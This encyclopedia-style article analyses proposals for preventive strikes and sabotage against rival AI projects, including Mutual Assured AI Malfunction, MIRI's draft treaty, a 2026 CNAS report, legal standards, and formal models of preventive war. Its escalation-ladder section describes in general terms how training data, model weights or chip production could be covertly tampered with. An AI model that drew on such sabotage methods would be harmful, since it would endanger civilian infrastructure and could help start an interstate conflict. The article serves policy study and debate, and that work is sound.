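# Preventive strikes and sabotage against suspected rival AI projects

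## What a preventive strike on an AI project would be

A preventive strike on an AI project is an attack by one state on another country's effort to build very powerful artificial intelligence, meant to end or delay that effort before it succeeds. Firing a missile at a data center would count, as would cutting a power line, using a computer worm to quietly spoil a model's training, or murdering a leading researcher. The attacker acts because it expects to be in a worse position later, even though the target is not about to attack anyone.

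Since 2025 a group of American strategists has argued that the United States and China will hold each other back by threatening attacks of this kind, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Critics think the threat is not credible, or that it could start a war if one side misreads the other. Much of the disagreement is about two factual questions: whether an attack would stop the program it hits, and how likely it is to hit a project that was not doing what the attacker suspected.

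### Preventive, pre-emptive and covert attacks

Military writers distinguish preventive from pre-emptive action by how near the danger is. A strike is pre-emptive when a state attacks first because it believes an enemy is about to attack. The textbook case is Israel's destruction of Egypt's air force on the ground in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed in Sinai, although historians still dispute whether Egypt was going to attack. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive, since Iraq had no bomb and could not have used one for years. Writers on AI often don't distinguish between the two, but the difference matters a good deal in law.

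Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, defines preventive attacks broadly in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He includes any use of armed force or related means, such as cyberattacks, to weaken an adversary before a possible conflict or to remove a threat altogether. He excludes the tools of normal peaceful competition, so limiting chip exports and hiring away a rival's engineers do not count, even if they do the rival serious harm.

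Sabotage is covert or deniable damage, by digital or physical means. The best-known digital case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Sabotage can also be preventive, but unlike an air raid, it may leave the victim unsure who did it or even unaware that the damage was deliberate.

A government can misjudge a rival's project in two ways. A false positive is the judgment that a rival is building the feared capability when it is not. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq believing it had active programs for weapons of mass destruction, but found none. A false negative is a failure to notice a dangerous project. Western governments largely missed the scale of the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program until a senior scientist defected in 1989.

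### What there is to attack

The feared capability is superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Chess programs have been better than every human player for decades, but only in one narrow domain. Superintelligence would have a similar advantage in science, engineering, persuasion and military planning at once. Much of the strategic literature is instead about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches human performance across a wide variety of tasks. Strategists care about AGI largely because they expect it to speed up the development of stronger AI.

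A frontier AI project is a company or state effort to build the most capable AI systems of its time. It needs many specialized chips, data centers to house them, and as much electricity as a town or city uses. It also needs staff who know how to make it all work, and the code and training methods they have developed. A training run, the long computation that produces a model, uses all of these. Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3.1 405B, which was small by 2026 standards, used about 16,000 Nvidia chips.

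A training run produces a file of model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which at two bytes each take up roughly 810 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. An attacker therefore faces two kinds of target. Chips and power plants are expensive, slow to replace and hard to hide, while weights and know-how can survive the loss of any building.

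Mueller's own list of targets is longer and includes chip foundries, power generation and transmission, factories that build AI into products, the models themselves, and people from researchers to investors. States have used, or planned to use, nearly all the methods he names against nuclear weapons programs, including missiles, assassination and coercive threats.

### Why a government might fear a rival's project

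Governments may fear that a rival's AI project will give it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the rival could impose its will on all others and keep that position. Mueller sorts the powers that AGI's advocates expect it to confer into four groups: offensive military and cyber power that others cannot resist, defenses good enough to stop a nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and control of information strong enough to reprogram an adversary's politics. A government that believed a hostile neighbor would gain even one of these might think its survival was at stake. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that this belief undercuts the case for racing. If superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, racing to build it raises the risk of war between great powers, because the other side can reason the same way.

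Some governments might also fear a rival's project even if the rival meant no harm. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, regard loss of human control as the default result of building superintelligence soon. On that view, the danger is nearly the same whoever builds it.

There are good reasons to doubt the premise. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the same volume as Mueller, argues that AGI is unlikely to give anyone high confidence in a disarming first strike against a state with well-positioned nuclear forces. The defender can use decoys, randomize movements and keep its systems off networks, and the attacker can never rehearse the actual strike. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, adds that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and could sometimes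 fail to do so.

But a leader only has to believe the premise to order an attack. Mueller's central point is that what leaders expect of AGI matters more for stability than what AGI can do. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge the probability of preventive war low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is relatively more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The attacker could therefore be the country that is already ahead, although the usual picture is of a country that is behind attacking the leading one.

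### The four judgments

Even if a government believes a rival's superintelligence would be intolerable, before attacking, it must still be right that the project exists, that the project is close to superintelligence, that an attack would stop it, and that the response would be bearable.

If the suspected project does not exist, the strike is a false positive. It destroys civilian property, probably kills people, and gives a state that was not racing a strong reason to start. This mistake is easier to make with AI than with uranium. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, note that the civilian and military uses of AI are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. A state's intentions are also hard to judge. CNAS finds China's approach to AGI a "messy and still-developing mix" and doubts that AGI guides Chinese developers the way it guides Silicon Valley.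 In a false negative, the attacker leaves the dangerous project running, perhaps while watching a more conspicuous one.

An attacker may be right that a rival project exists but wrong about how close it is to its goal, which could be years away. If the attacker overestimates the project's progress and strikes too early, it loses the time in which diplomacy or technical failure might have solved the problem, and it teaches the rival to hide. If it underestimates progress and strikes after the weights exist and copies have spread, it may face an enemy that already has the weapon it feared. Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that anyone could time such an attack well. He expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", unevenly across fields, with no obvious threshold at which to act. Barnett and Scher are less pessimistic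 about visibility, at least for now, because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips. The two positions are partly compatible, because chips are evidence that a large project exists but much weaker evidence of how near it is to success.

In practice, decision-makers may get only someone's claim. *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise that RAND built around two such claims. Players first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company said it had crossed a performance threshold that amounted to AGI. The intelligence reports showed a decision to pursue AGI but no progress toward it, and the company stood to gain from its announcement because it was asking for government support.

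An attack that fails to stop the project only delays it, and the attacker still faces the full political consequences. The victim rebuilds, or continues elsewhere from a saved copy of the weights, with more secrecy and determination. Mazarr thinks this is the likely result between the United States and China, since neither can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He assumes an attacker would need to hit that many, but the number would be smaller if one project were far ahead of the rest and depended on a few sites.

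Misjudging the response can turn a limited strike into a general war. In September 2026 Hu Xijin, the former editor of the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, wrote that China should treat an American strike on its data centers as a declaration of war and retaliate against the American mainland as well as bases in Asia. The Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 reported his remarks in *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026). Hu holds no office and said his aim was deterrence, so his article is poor evidence of what Beijing would do, but it gives an attacker little reason to count on a restrained response. A government can also overestimate the danger of retaliation and forgo a strike that it would have survived.

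What a state considers bearable depends on the alternative. Mueller cites Japan in 1941, which chose a disastrous war because its leaders thought the status quo was worse. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, lays out the argument for MAIM in steps that follow the same logic. China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, so it would attack or threaten to, and the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. In the last step, China is betting that the United States will show restraint even though China has just attacked or threatened it.

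Improving the odds of being right on one of the four judgments can also worsen them on another. Waiting gives an attacker better evidence that the project exists and is close, but leaves less time in which an attack could still stop it. A bigger strike is more likely to stop the project but also more likely to start a war, while Mueller notes that attacks small enough to conceal may have limited effects. The chance of being right on all four judgments is also much lower than the chance of being right on any one. If a government had an 80 percent chance of being right on each, and the four were independent, it would be right on all of them about 41 percent of the time. These numbers are only an illustration, and real errors would not be independent, because a rival that hides its project well makes all four judgments harder.

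A preventive strike also assumes that the rival would use its advantage. In a passage that Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, Burdette and Demelash include among their variables whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. A government could be right about the project, its progress, the attack and the response, and still have attacked a country that would never have used its advantage.

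### The legal position

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against each other. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". On a strict reading, the attack must have begun. Many governments and lawyers also accept self-defense against an imminent attack, and they take their test of imminence from the *Caroline* affair. In 1837 a British force from Canada crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later said that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

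A training run does not come near that standard. It lasts weeks or months, which leaves time for protest, negotiation and sanctions, and the finished model harms nobody until someone uses it or it escapes control. The reference entry *Preemptive Strike* gives the usual view that international law allows the first use of force against an imminent threat but not a distant one. Mueller is a little more cautious, writing that pre-emptive war may be legal but preventive war usually is not.

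Governments have tried to loosen the standard of imminence. The United States argued in its National Security Strategy of 2002 that the standard had to adapt to enemies who strike without visible preparation, and some lawyers now judge imminence by whether the defender is about to lose its last chance to act. An advocate of bombing a data center could use that test, but would still need evidence that the rival meant to attack, and a training run is not such evidence. The Security Council can authorize force against a more distant threat, but the United States and China can each veto it. The law on cyber sabotage is less settled, because states disagree about how much damage a hostile operation must do to count as a use of force.

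### The missing direct evidence

No state is publicly known to have attacked an AI project to prevent superintelligence. Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March 2026 were part of a war that had other causes. Mazarr sees no sign so far that either Washington or Beijing thinks in terms of preventive attack, though by August 2026 CNAS was urging the American government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China. Skillful sabotage might also be missing from the public record, because a company could blame a bug for its failed training run.

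That leaves indirect evidence, and each kind has a weakness of its own.

| Kind of evidence | What it can help to answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals by strategists | What an attacker might try, and why | A recommendation is not a government's plan |
| Formal models | When uncertainty makes an attack look worthwhile | The results depend on assumptions that nobody can yet check against AI cases |
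| Attacks on nuclear programs | Whether strikes end a program or only delay it | The cases are few, and nobody can copy enriched uranium the way they can copy weights |
| Statistical comparisons of those attacks | Whether strikes work on average | States choose to hit the targets they expect to be able to destroy |
| Intelligence failures | How false positives arise and survive scrutiny | Famous failures give no error rate, because correct estimates attract less study |
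| False alarms in nuclear early warning | How people handle a mistaken signal under pressure | Those decisions took minutes; suspicion of an AI project would build over months |
| Crisis exercises | How officials and experts reason about the choice | The players bear no consequences, and the designers decide what they know |
| Observation of AI projects and data centers | What outsiders can detect, and what an attack would break | The technology changes quickly, and intelligence agencies see things the public does not |

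## Proposals to threaten or attack rival AI projects

Most of the published proposals for attacking AI projects come from American researchers and think tanks.

### Airstrikes to enforce a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, brought the idea of attacking AI projects to a wide audience in a March 2023 essay for *Time*. Thousands of people, including some prominent AI researchers, were signing an open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Yudkowsky called instead for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips anyway, he wrote, the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". MIRI's *Refining MAIM*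 (2025) opens with this line.

Yudkowsky accepted that enforcing the ban carried some risk of nuclear war. He thought it was worth the risk because he believed that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, including its builders. Under his scheme, the existence of the cluster is enough to trigger an attack, so the attacker is less likely to strike because of a mistake about the owner's intentions or progress. But a cluster built for harmless research would also be a target.

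### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed threatening rival AI projects with sabotage, without a worldwide ban. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, also deals with economic competition and with keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, but most of the debate has been about the sabotage proposal, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

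Their premise is that a rival's artificial superintelligence (ASI) threatens other states whether or not the rival controls it. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a summary of the paper, says that a state that builds and controls a highly capable AI threatens the survival of its peers, while a state that loses control of its AI endangers everyone. Reassurance can therefore do little, because a promise to use the AI peacefully is worthless if the builder loses control of it, and good safety engineering doesn't reassure a country that expects to be dominated. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give the example of Russia, which they don't expect to believe American assurances.

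Two critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, doubted that either superpower could get far enough ahead for this to matter, since the United States and China were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a lead of a few months could become a decisive strategic advantage through an "intelligence recursion", their term for AI research and development that runs without humans. The first state to achieve this could multiply its research effort. As evidence that this could realistically happen, they quoted company leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has written that a temporary lead could become a durable one. Such statements show what the companies are aiming for, but not whether they will achieve it.

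*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, rejects the premise. It argues that AGI would face many of the battlefield obstacles that already make decisive victory over a great power so hard. If policymakers accept this, preventive conflict over AGI should be unlikely. MAIM depends on policymakers holding a view closer to Hendrycks's.

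If they do, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to have a range of ways to interfere, which together form an escalation ladder, a ranked series of hostile steps:

1. Espionage, to learn what the rival is building and how far it has got.
2. Covert sabotage. Insiders or hackers tamper with training data, model weights or chip production, and the finished model turns out worse than its makers expected.
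3. Open cyberattack, for example on a data center's cooling system or a nearby power plant.
4. Physical attack on data centers, which the three authors think states would probably not need.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

Gradual escalation gives the rival a chance to back down before the attacker uses its harshest measures, as MIRI notes, and it suits an attacker who doesn't know whether milder methods will work. But it takes time. A saboteur who has corrupted a training run may have to wait weeks to learn whether the model came out badly. A government that thought it had only weeks to act might therefore start with harsher measures.

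Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are easy to damage at present. The data centers are too large and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, most labs have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. MAIM's critics dispute whether such damage would stop a project or only slow it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends ways for governments to keep the arrangement stable. Rivals should tell each other in advance how they would escalate, and talk regularly about which activities they would not tolerate. They should put data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They should let others verify what their chips are doing, through inspections that AI could help carry out or through hardware that reports its location. And they should avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals lose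 the ability to sabotage them. This last recommendation has a precedent in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses, partly so that each would remain open to the other's retaliation.

Hendrycks and his co-authors present MAIM as a description of the position the AI powers are already in, not as a call to attack anyone. IAPS also reads the paper as a forecast that countries will forcibly stop each other from racing to superintelligence. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* says that states fearing for their survival "may preventively sabotage" competing projects, while in a published text of the paper they only threaten to. But the authors also recommend a good deal. Hendrycks and Khoja want international norms to become more accepting of efforts to disrupt a rival's superintelligence project, and they call the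 threat of sabotage a proportionate and justifiable response to a bid for complete power. Although they do not seem to want a data center bombed, they want governments to be ready and willing to attack, because otherwise the threat would deter nobody.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name is a play on mutual assured destruction (MAD), though the proposal resembles MAD less than the name suggests. Under MAD, two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, and neither strikes first because it would gain nothing by doing so.

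| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off the response | A nuclear attack | A project that a rival judges to be nearing dominance |
| What the responder must find out | Whether missiles are coming or have landed | What an AI can do, and how soon it will do more |
| How certain the response is | Close to certain, if enough weapons survive | Uncertain, since a government must choose to attack first |
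| What the response achieves | It punishes the attacker but saves nobody | It may end the danger, or only delay it |
| Whether it needs a known culprit | Yes, or there is nobody to retaliate against | No, according to Hendrycks and Khoja, since a rival only has to expect its project to fail |

Cold War strategists worried that nobody would believe a threat of nuclear retaliation, because destroying the enemy's cities does a country no good once it has lost its own. A state that sabotages a rival's AI project benefits by setting that project back. This could make the threat easier to believe, but it also gives the attacker a reason to act early. A country that attacks nobody can expect to be left alone under mutual assured destruction (MAD), barring a false alarm, but under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) it can be attacked for what it is building.

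Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this. They say that MAD relies on retaliation while MAIM relies on pre-emption, and they find it unhelpful to judge one by the assumptions of the other. They also expect less of MAIM, which has to hold only for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify. They compare MAIM to American "preemption" of Iran's nuclear program, which was preventive in the usual military terms. This is not an encouraging example of deterrence, because years of threats did not persuade Iran to give up enrichment, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

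Hendrycks and Khoja quote a related objection from Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, that a state loses its superintelligence program whether it halts out of fear or carries on and gets sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. In a hypothetical case where a government values success at 100 times what it would lose if saboteurs wrecked its project, racing is worth the gamble unless the sabotage is about 99 percent certain to work. The figures are invented, but MAIM's proponents describe the prize as domination of all rivals, so a high ratio is not far-fetched. A cautious leadership might still hold back, which MIRI counts in MAIM's favor.

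The threat could be strengthened by adding punishment, so that the racing state loses more than its project. MIRI thinks MAIM would probably need this, but that it would be much more dangerous because it means attacking targets unconnected with AI. Strategists generally regard deterrence by denial, which threatens only to make the unwanted act fail, as more stable than deterrence by punishment.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threats would be useful even against a state determined to race, because it would have to spend money on protection instead of research. The state might also choose safer methods if rivals tied their most severe threats to the riskiest ones, but both sides would need to know which methods those are.

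### Where the red line would be

A red line is a stated threshold that is meant to trigger a response when crossed. Hendrycks has proposed thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research as a red line for MAIM. He expects this recursive process to take months, and he expects rivals to be able to see and disrupt it. *Superintelligence Strategy* also lists expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattack among the capabilities it considers critical.

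MIRI thinks the proposal's main flaw is that it lacks clear lines that anyone can monitor. Full automation comes very late, and a company that already lets its AIs write software on their own might need only a short time to set them to work on their successors, or on a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. A rival would have to notice the change and respond within that time.

There is also no obvious point at which the line is crossed. If AIs did 30 percent of a company's research one year and 60 percent the next, a rival would not have clear grounds to attack in any particular week. MIRI compares this to salami slicing, the tactic of taking disputed territory in pieces too small to fight over. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, which would also make it hard to tell when the line had been crossed.

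Moving the line back to an earlier capability creates other problems. A model that is better at programming is usually also better at AI research, so a developer can approach the line without aiming for it. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government has to judge from outside. Developers also keep improving models after training, through further tuning and added software tools, so test results may be out of date within months.

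Inspections would help, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. MIRI considers this circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't detect, and it couldn't detect them until the threat had secured inspections. The government would have to threaten something else, such as ordinary AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, and MIRI thinks other states would have good reason to resist that as blackmail.

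Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the recursion is a usable red line, and that by most projections it would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They add that deterrence does not need exact lines. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Courts also enforce laws that contain vague words like "reasonable". They accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would be useless.

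Vague threats sometimes work, but the examples of the power grid and the legal term "reasonable" don't carry over well to MAIM. A country knows at once when it suffers a blackout, whereas under MAIM a government has to judge gradual changes inside a rival's buildings before they have done any harm. No one can be sure that vagueness has protected the grid either, since a rival may simply not have wanted to start a war. The word "reasonable" works in law because a court decides the disputed cases and its ruling binds both parties, but no court could do this for Washington and Beijing if they disagreed about whether a training run had gone too far.

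Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if talks fail, small early attacks can show a rival that it has crossed a line. This is in tension with their claim that MAIM doesn't need attribution. A rival that expects anonymous sabotage might be discouraged, but it can't learn that it has crossed a line from a failure it blames on its own software. To make the warning clear, the attacker has to give up some deniability, which raises the risk of retaliation.

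Their treatment of secrecy is more troubling. If a rival protects its project heavily and refuses to negotiate despite these early attacks, they write, other states "will have ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". But a company might do all this because it fears thieves, or because somebody has just sabotaged it. A government that followed their reasoning could attack a harmless project, watch its owners tighten security, and wrongly take that as proof that the project was a threat.

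Rehman and his colleagues warned that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this raises the odds of conflict, but they say the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. That is partly true, since governments would fear each other anyway. But a government that has publicly promised to act at a certain threshold also has its reputation to protect, and would find it harder to wait when the evidence was doubtful.

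### Protective action under a draft treaty

In April 2025, MIRI suggested drawing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, because outsiders can monitor hardware more easily than capability. Its researchers developed this idea in a November 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a fortieth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. It would also require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

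The draft treaty allows attacks on violators, which it calls protective actions. If there is credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that state has signed, a party may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. Except in an emergency, the attacker must first try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must say publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other parties promise not to treat the attack as aggression and not to retaliate.

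An attacker would have better evidence under this treaty than under MAIM, from inspectors and chip registers, and less to fear afterward. But each state would still judge the evidence for itself, and its decision would be reviewed only after it had acted. The target's intentions would also matter again, although they did not in Yudkowsky's essay. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, so some owners would surely break the rules by hiding a few chips. Hardly any of these owners would be building superintelligence, and someone would have to identify the ones who were before force was used.

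The treaty would also give strikes only limited legal protection. A treaty cannot bind countries that have not joined it, and under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's obligations under the Charter prevail over its other agreements. A strike on a country outside the treaty would therefore face the same objections as a strike without a treaty. The arrangement would work best between the United States and China if both had signed. The promise not to retaliate would matter most in that case, but it is doubtful that either country would keep it while the other bombed its data centers.

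### The CNAS report of 2026

Hendrycks and MIRI wrote mainly about how to keep anyone from racing to superintelligence. Jacob Stokes's August 2026 report for CNAS, *Superpowers and AGI*, covers the narrower question of what the United States should do if China was about to get there first. Stokes, a national security official in the Obama administration, thought a sudden Chinese breakthrough was possible, for instance in robotics, although the United States was then months ahead.

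Stokes's options range from diplomacy to espionage, cyberattack and force, according to 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), an article on a Chinese-language news site in Canada. Force would mean striking the data centers that train and run China's system, possibly before China had AGI. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes on a milder option, in which the "laggard state" sabotages the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thought cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He also considered stealing the technology, though he admitted that American intelligence had not been organized for that kind of theft for decades.

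Stokes called bombing the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war, according to the French technology site Developpez.com in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. The summary and recommendations of the CNAS report propose an exercise on stopping China and preparations to steal AGI technology, but do not mention strikes. Headlines about bombing therefore gave that option more weight than Stokes did.

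But at an online event on September 3, 2026, he said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such action. This could help, because a government that sets its standard of evidence in calm conditions may be less likely to lower it in a crisis. It may also learn that no obtainable intelligence would meet the standard. The risks are that planning makes the option seem normal and that the other side hears about it.

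William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, raised an objection similar to the false-positive problem. According to 华侨网, he called it extremely reckless to strike data centers over how China might or might not use them in the future, and warned of a war between two nuclear powers.

Chinese coverage was quick and hostile. 观察者网 published *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026) on the morning of September 4, and 华侨网 carried the same article that day. The article accused Stokes of using a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. The next day, 看看新闻 published *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), which featured comments by Peng Jiahao of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. Its headline attributed the proposal to American desperation.

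Like Hu Xijin's call for retaliation the same month, these were media reactions, not official ones. The 华侨网 article told readers that a think tank's report is not American policy. It reported that Stokes, a former White House official, had proposed preventive strikes, but left out his warning that they were the option most likely to start a war.

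## Models of when uncertainty leads to preventive war

Hendrycks and his critics disagree about whether a government would attack a rival over a technology that has not yet harmed anyone. Political scientists have long asked a similar question about armies and nuclear weapons: why would leaders who understand their situation start a war that leaves both sides poorer? Many have tried to answer it with mathematical models in which two states bargain over something valuable and can fight if they don't like the terms.

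### Why a coming shift in power can cause war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon argues that because war is destructive, there should always be some peaceful settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. He gives two reasons why rational states might still fail to reach one. Each side may know things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and have a motive to bluff, or the two sides may be unable to commit themselves to keeping a bargain. He explains preventive war as a result of this inability to commit.

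In his model, one state is growing stronger. In each period it demands a share of the disputed prize, and the declining state either accepts or goes to war, with the winner dictating terms from then on. Both states know each other's aims and the odds of winning now and later. The rising state would like to promise to keep its future demands modest, since that could spare it a war while it is weak. But both know that once it is strong, it will do best by demanding as much as the other will give up without a fight, so it can credibly offer only a concession today. If even the whole prize today would not make up for what the declining state stands to lose later, the declining state attacks.

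*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that bargaining fails when power shifts by more than the surplus the two sides save by not fighting. For preventive war between patient states, this condition reduces to Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in the rival's chance of winning a war and d is the fraction of the prize that war destroys.

Suppose war would destroy 20 percent of the prize, and the rival's chance of winning is 30 percent now but will soon be 80 percent. If the declining state fights now, it has a 70 percent chance of winning the remaining 80 percent of the prize, an average of 56 percent. If it waits, the rival will be able to insist on 64 percent (80 percent of 80 percent), leaving the declining state 36 percent, so it fights now. At this level of destruction, the declining state will fight whenever the rival's chance of winning is going to rise by more than 25 percentage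 points.

A war can also be too destructive to be worth starting. If fighting would destroy half the prize or more, Δ would have to exceed 100 percentage points to justify an attack, which is impossible. A nuclear war between the United States and China would probably destroy more than half the prize. So however large the advantage from superintelligence, the commitment problem gives either country a reason to attack only if it expects the fighting to stay limited.

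Fearon stresses that the declining state in this model fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. It doesn't have to expect an invasion. His example is 1914, when the growth of Russian power alarmed German and Austrian leaders. Even if Russia never attacked them, it could push harder in the Balkans once it was stronger, and nobody could have enforced a Russian promise to hold back. Fearon thinks this made German leaders more willing to risk war, but he doubts that it caused the war by itself.

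### Attacking without proof

Both states in Fearon's model can see the shift in power coming. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, drop that assumption. They point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investment, which a state chooses whether to make. If its adversary can see the investment perfectly, there is peace, because the adversary can deter the investment by threatening to attack as soon as work begins.

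War becomes possible when a state can hide its work on a weapon. The state may be tempted to build in secret and reveal the weapon only once it is finished. Its adversary knows this, so a lack of evidence does little to reassure it, and it may attack without conclusive proof. Debs and Monteiro apply this argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. A reply on the political science blog Duck of Minerva argues that weapons inspections can make a promise not to build more believable, because they make building harder.

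A preventive war can hit the wrong country even when both sides are rational. If a government never attacked without proof, its rivals could safely build in secret, and it would then have good reason to attack. If it always attacked, and its attacks usually worked, its rivals would stop building, and it would have no reason to attack. In the only stable outcome, rivals sometimes build and the government sometimes attacks, so some attacks will hit a state that was not building anything.

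*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a nuclear program that advances by chance over time, while a rival state learns of its progress partly by chance. Once the weapon exists, no war occurs, because the two sides settle on terms that reflect the new balance of power. An attack therefore has to come before the program is finished, but an early attack may waste lives and money on a program that would have stalled anyway. If the two sides have no deal, the rival waits to attack until the weapon seems imminent.

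Bad luck can then lead the observer to underestimate the program's progress, so that the weapon comes as a surprise, or to think the program is nearly finished when it is not and start what Bas and Coe call a "mistaken" preventive war. They find that the actual progress of nuclear programs and intelligence estimates of that progress together explain the outcomes of most real confrontations between a would-be nuclear state and a potential attacker.

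They also find that better monitoring, or measures that delay a program, can encourage proliferation. For example, a government confident in its monitoring might watch a program instead of offering concessions for a deal at the start. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* lists sabotage and the ability to attack among other measures that may backfire. The model only partly applies to AI, because it requires a clear moment at which the weapon exists. If superintelligence arrives in many small steps, an observer can't tell how long it is safe to wait.

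### The strike threshold

How sure should a government be before it attacks? A simple calculation, which leaves out the bargaining, gives a rough answer. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, q the chance that a strike would stop it, L the loss if the rival succeeds, and C the cost of striking. If the government does nothing, its expected loss is pL. If it strikes, it pays C for certain and still loses L when the threat is real and the strike fails, so its expected loss is C + p(1 − q)L. Striking is better when

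p > C/(qL).

Suppose C is 20, in arbitrary units, and q is 0.5. A government that puts L at 100 should strike only if it thinks the threat is at least 40 percent likely to be real. For a more alarmed government that puts L at 1,000, the threshold is 4 percent. The two governments may have the same intelligence and equally good judgment, and differ only in how bad they think losing the race would be.

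Focusing on a large L can, however, lead a government to overlook a large C. Suppose the alarmed government's strike could start a war as bad as the loss it is meant to prevent. A 2 percent chance of that war adds 20 to C and doubles the threshold to 8 percent. An 18 percent chance raises the threshold to 40 percent, the same as the calm government's. Anyone who argues for a strike by pointing to enormous stakes should therefore count the possible war on the same scale.

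RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty about AI could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks when the size and nearness of the danger are unclear. If the calm government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that L is 1,000 rather than 100, its average L rises to 190 and its threshold falls from 40 to about 21 percent. But doubts about whether the rival is close to success lower p, which makes the threshold harder to reach.

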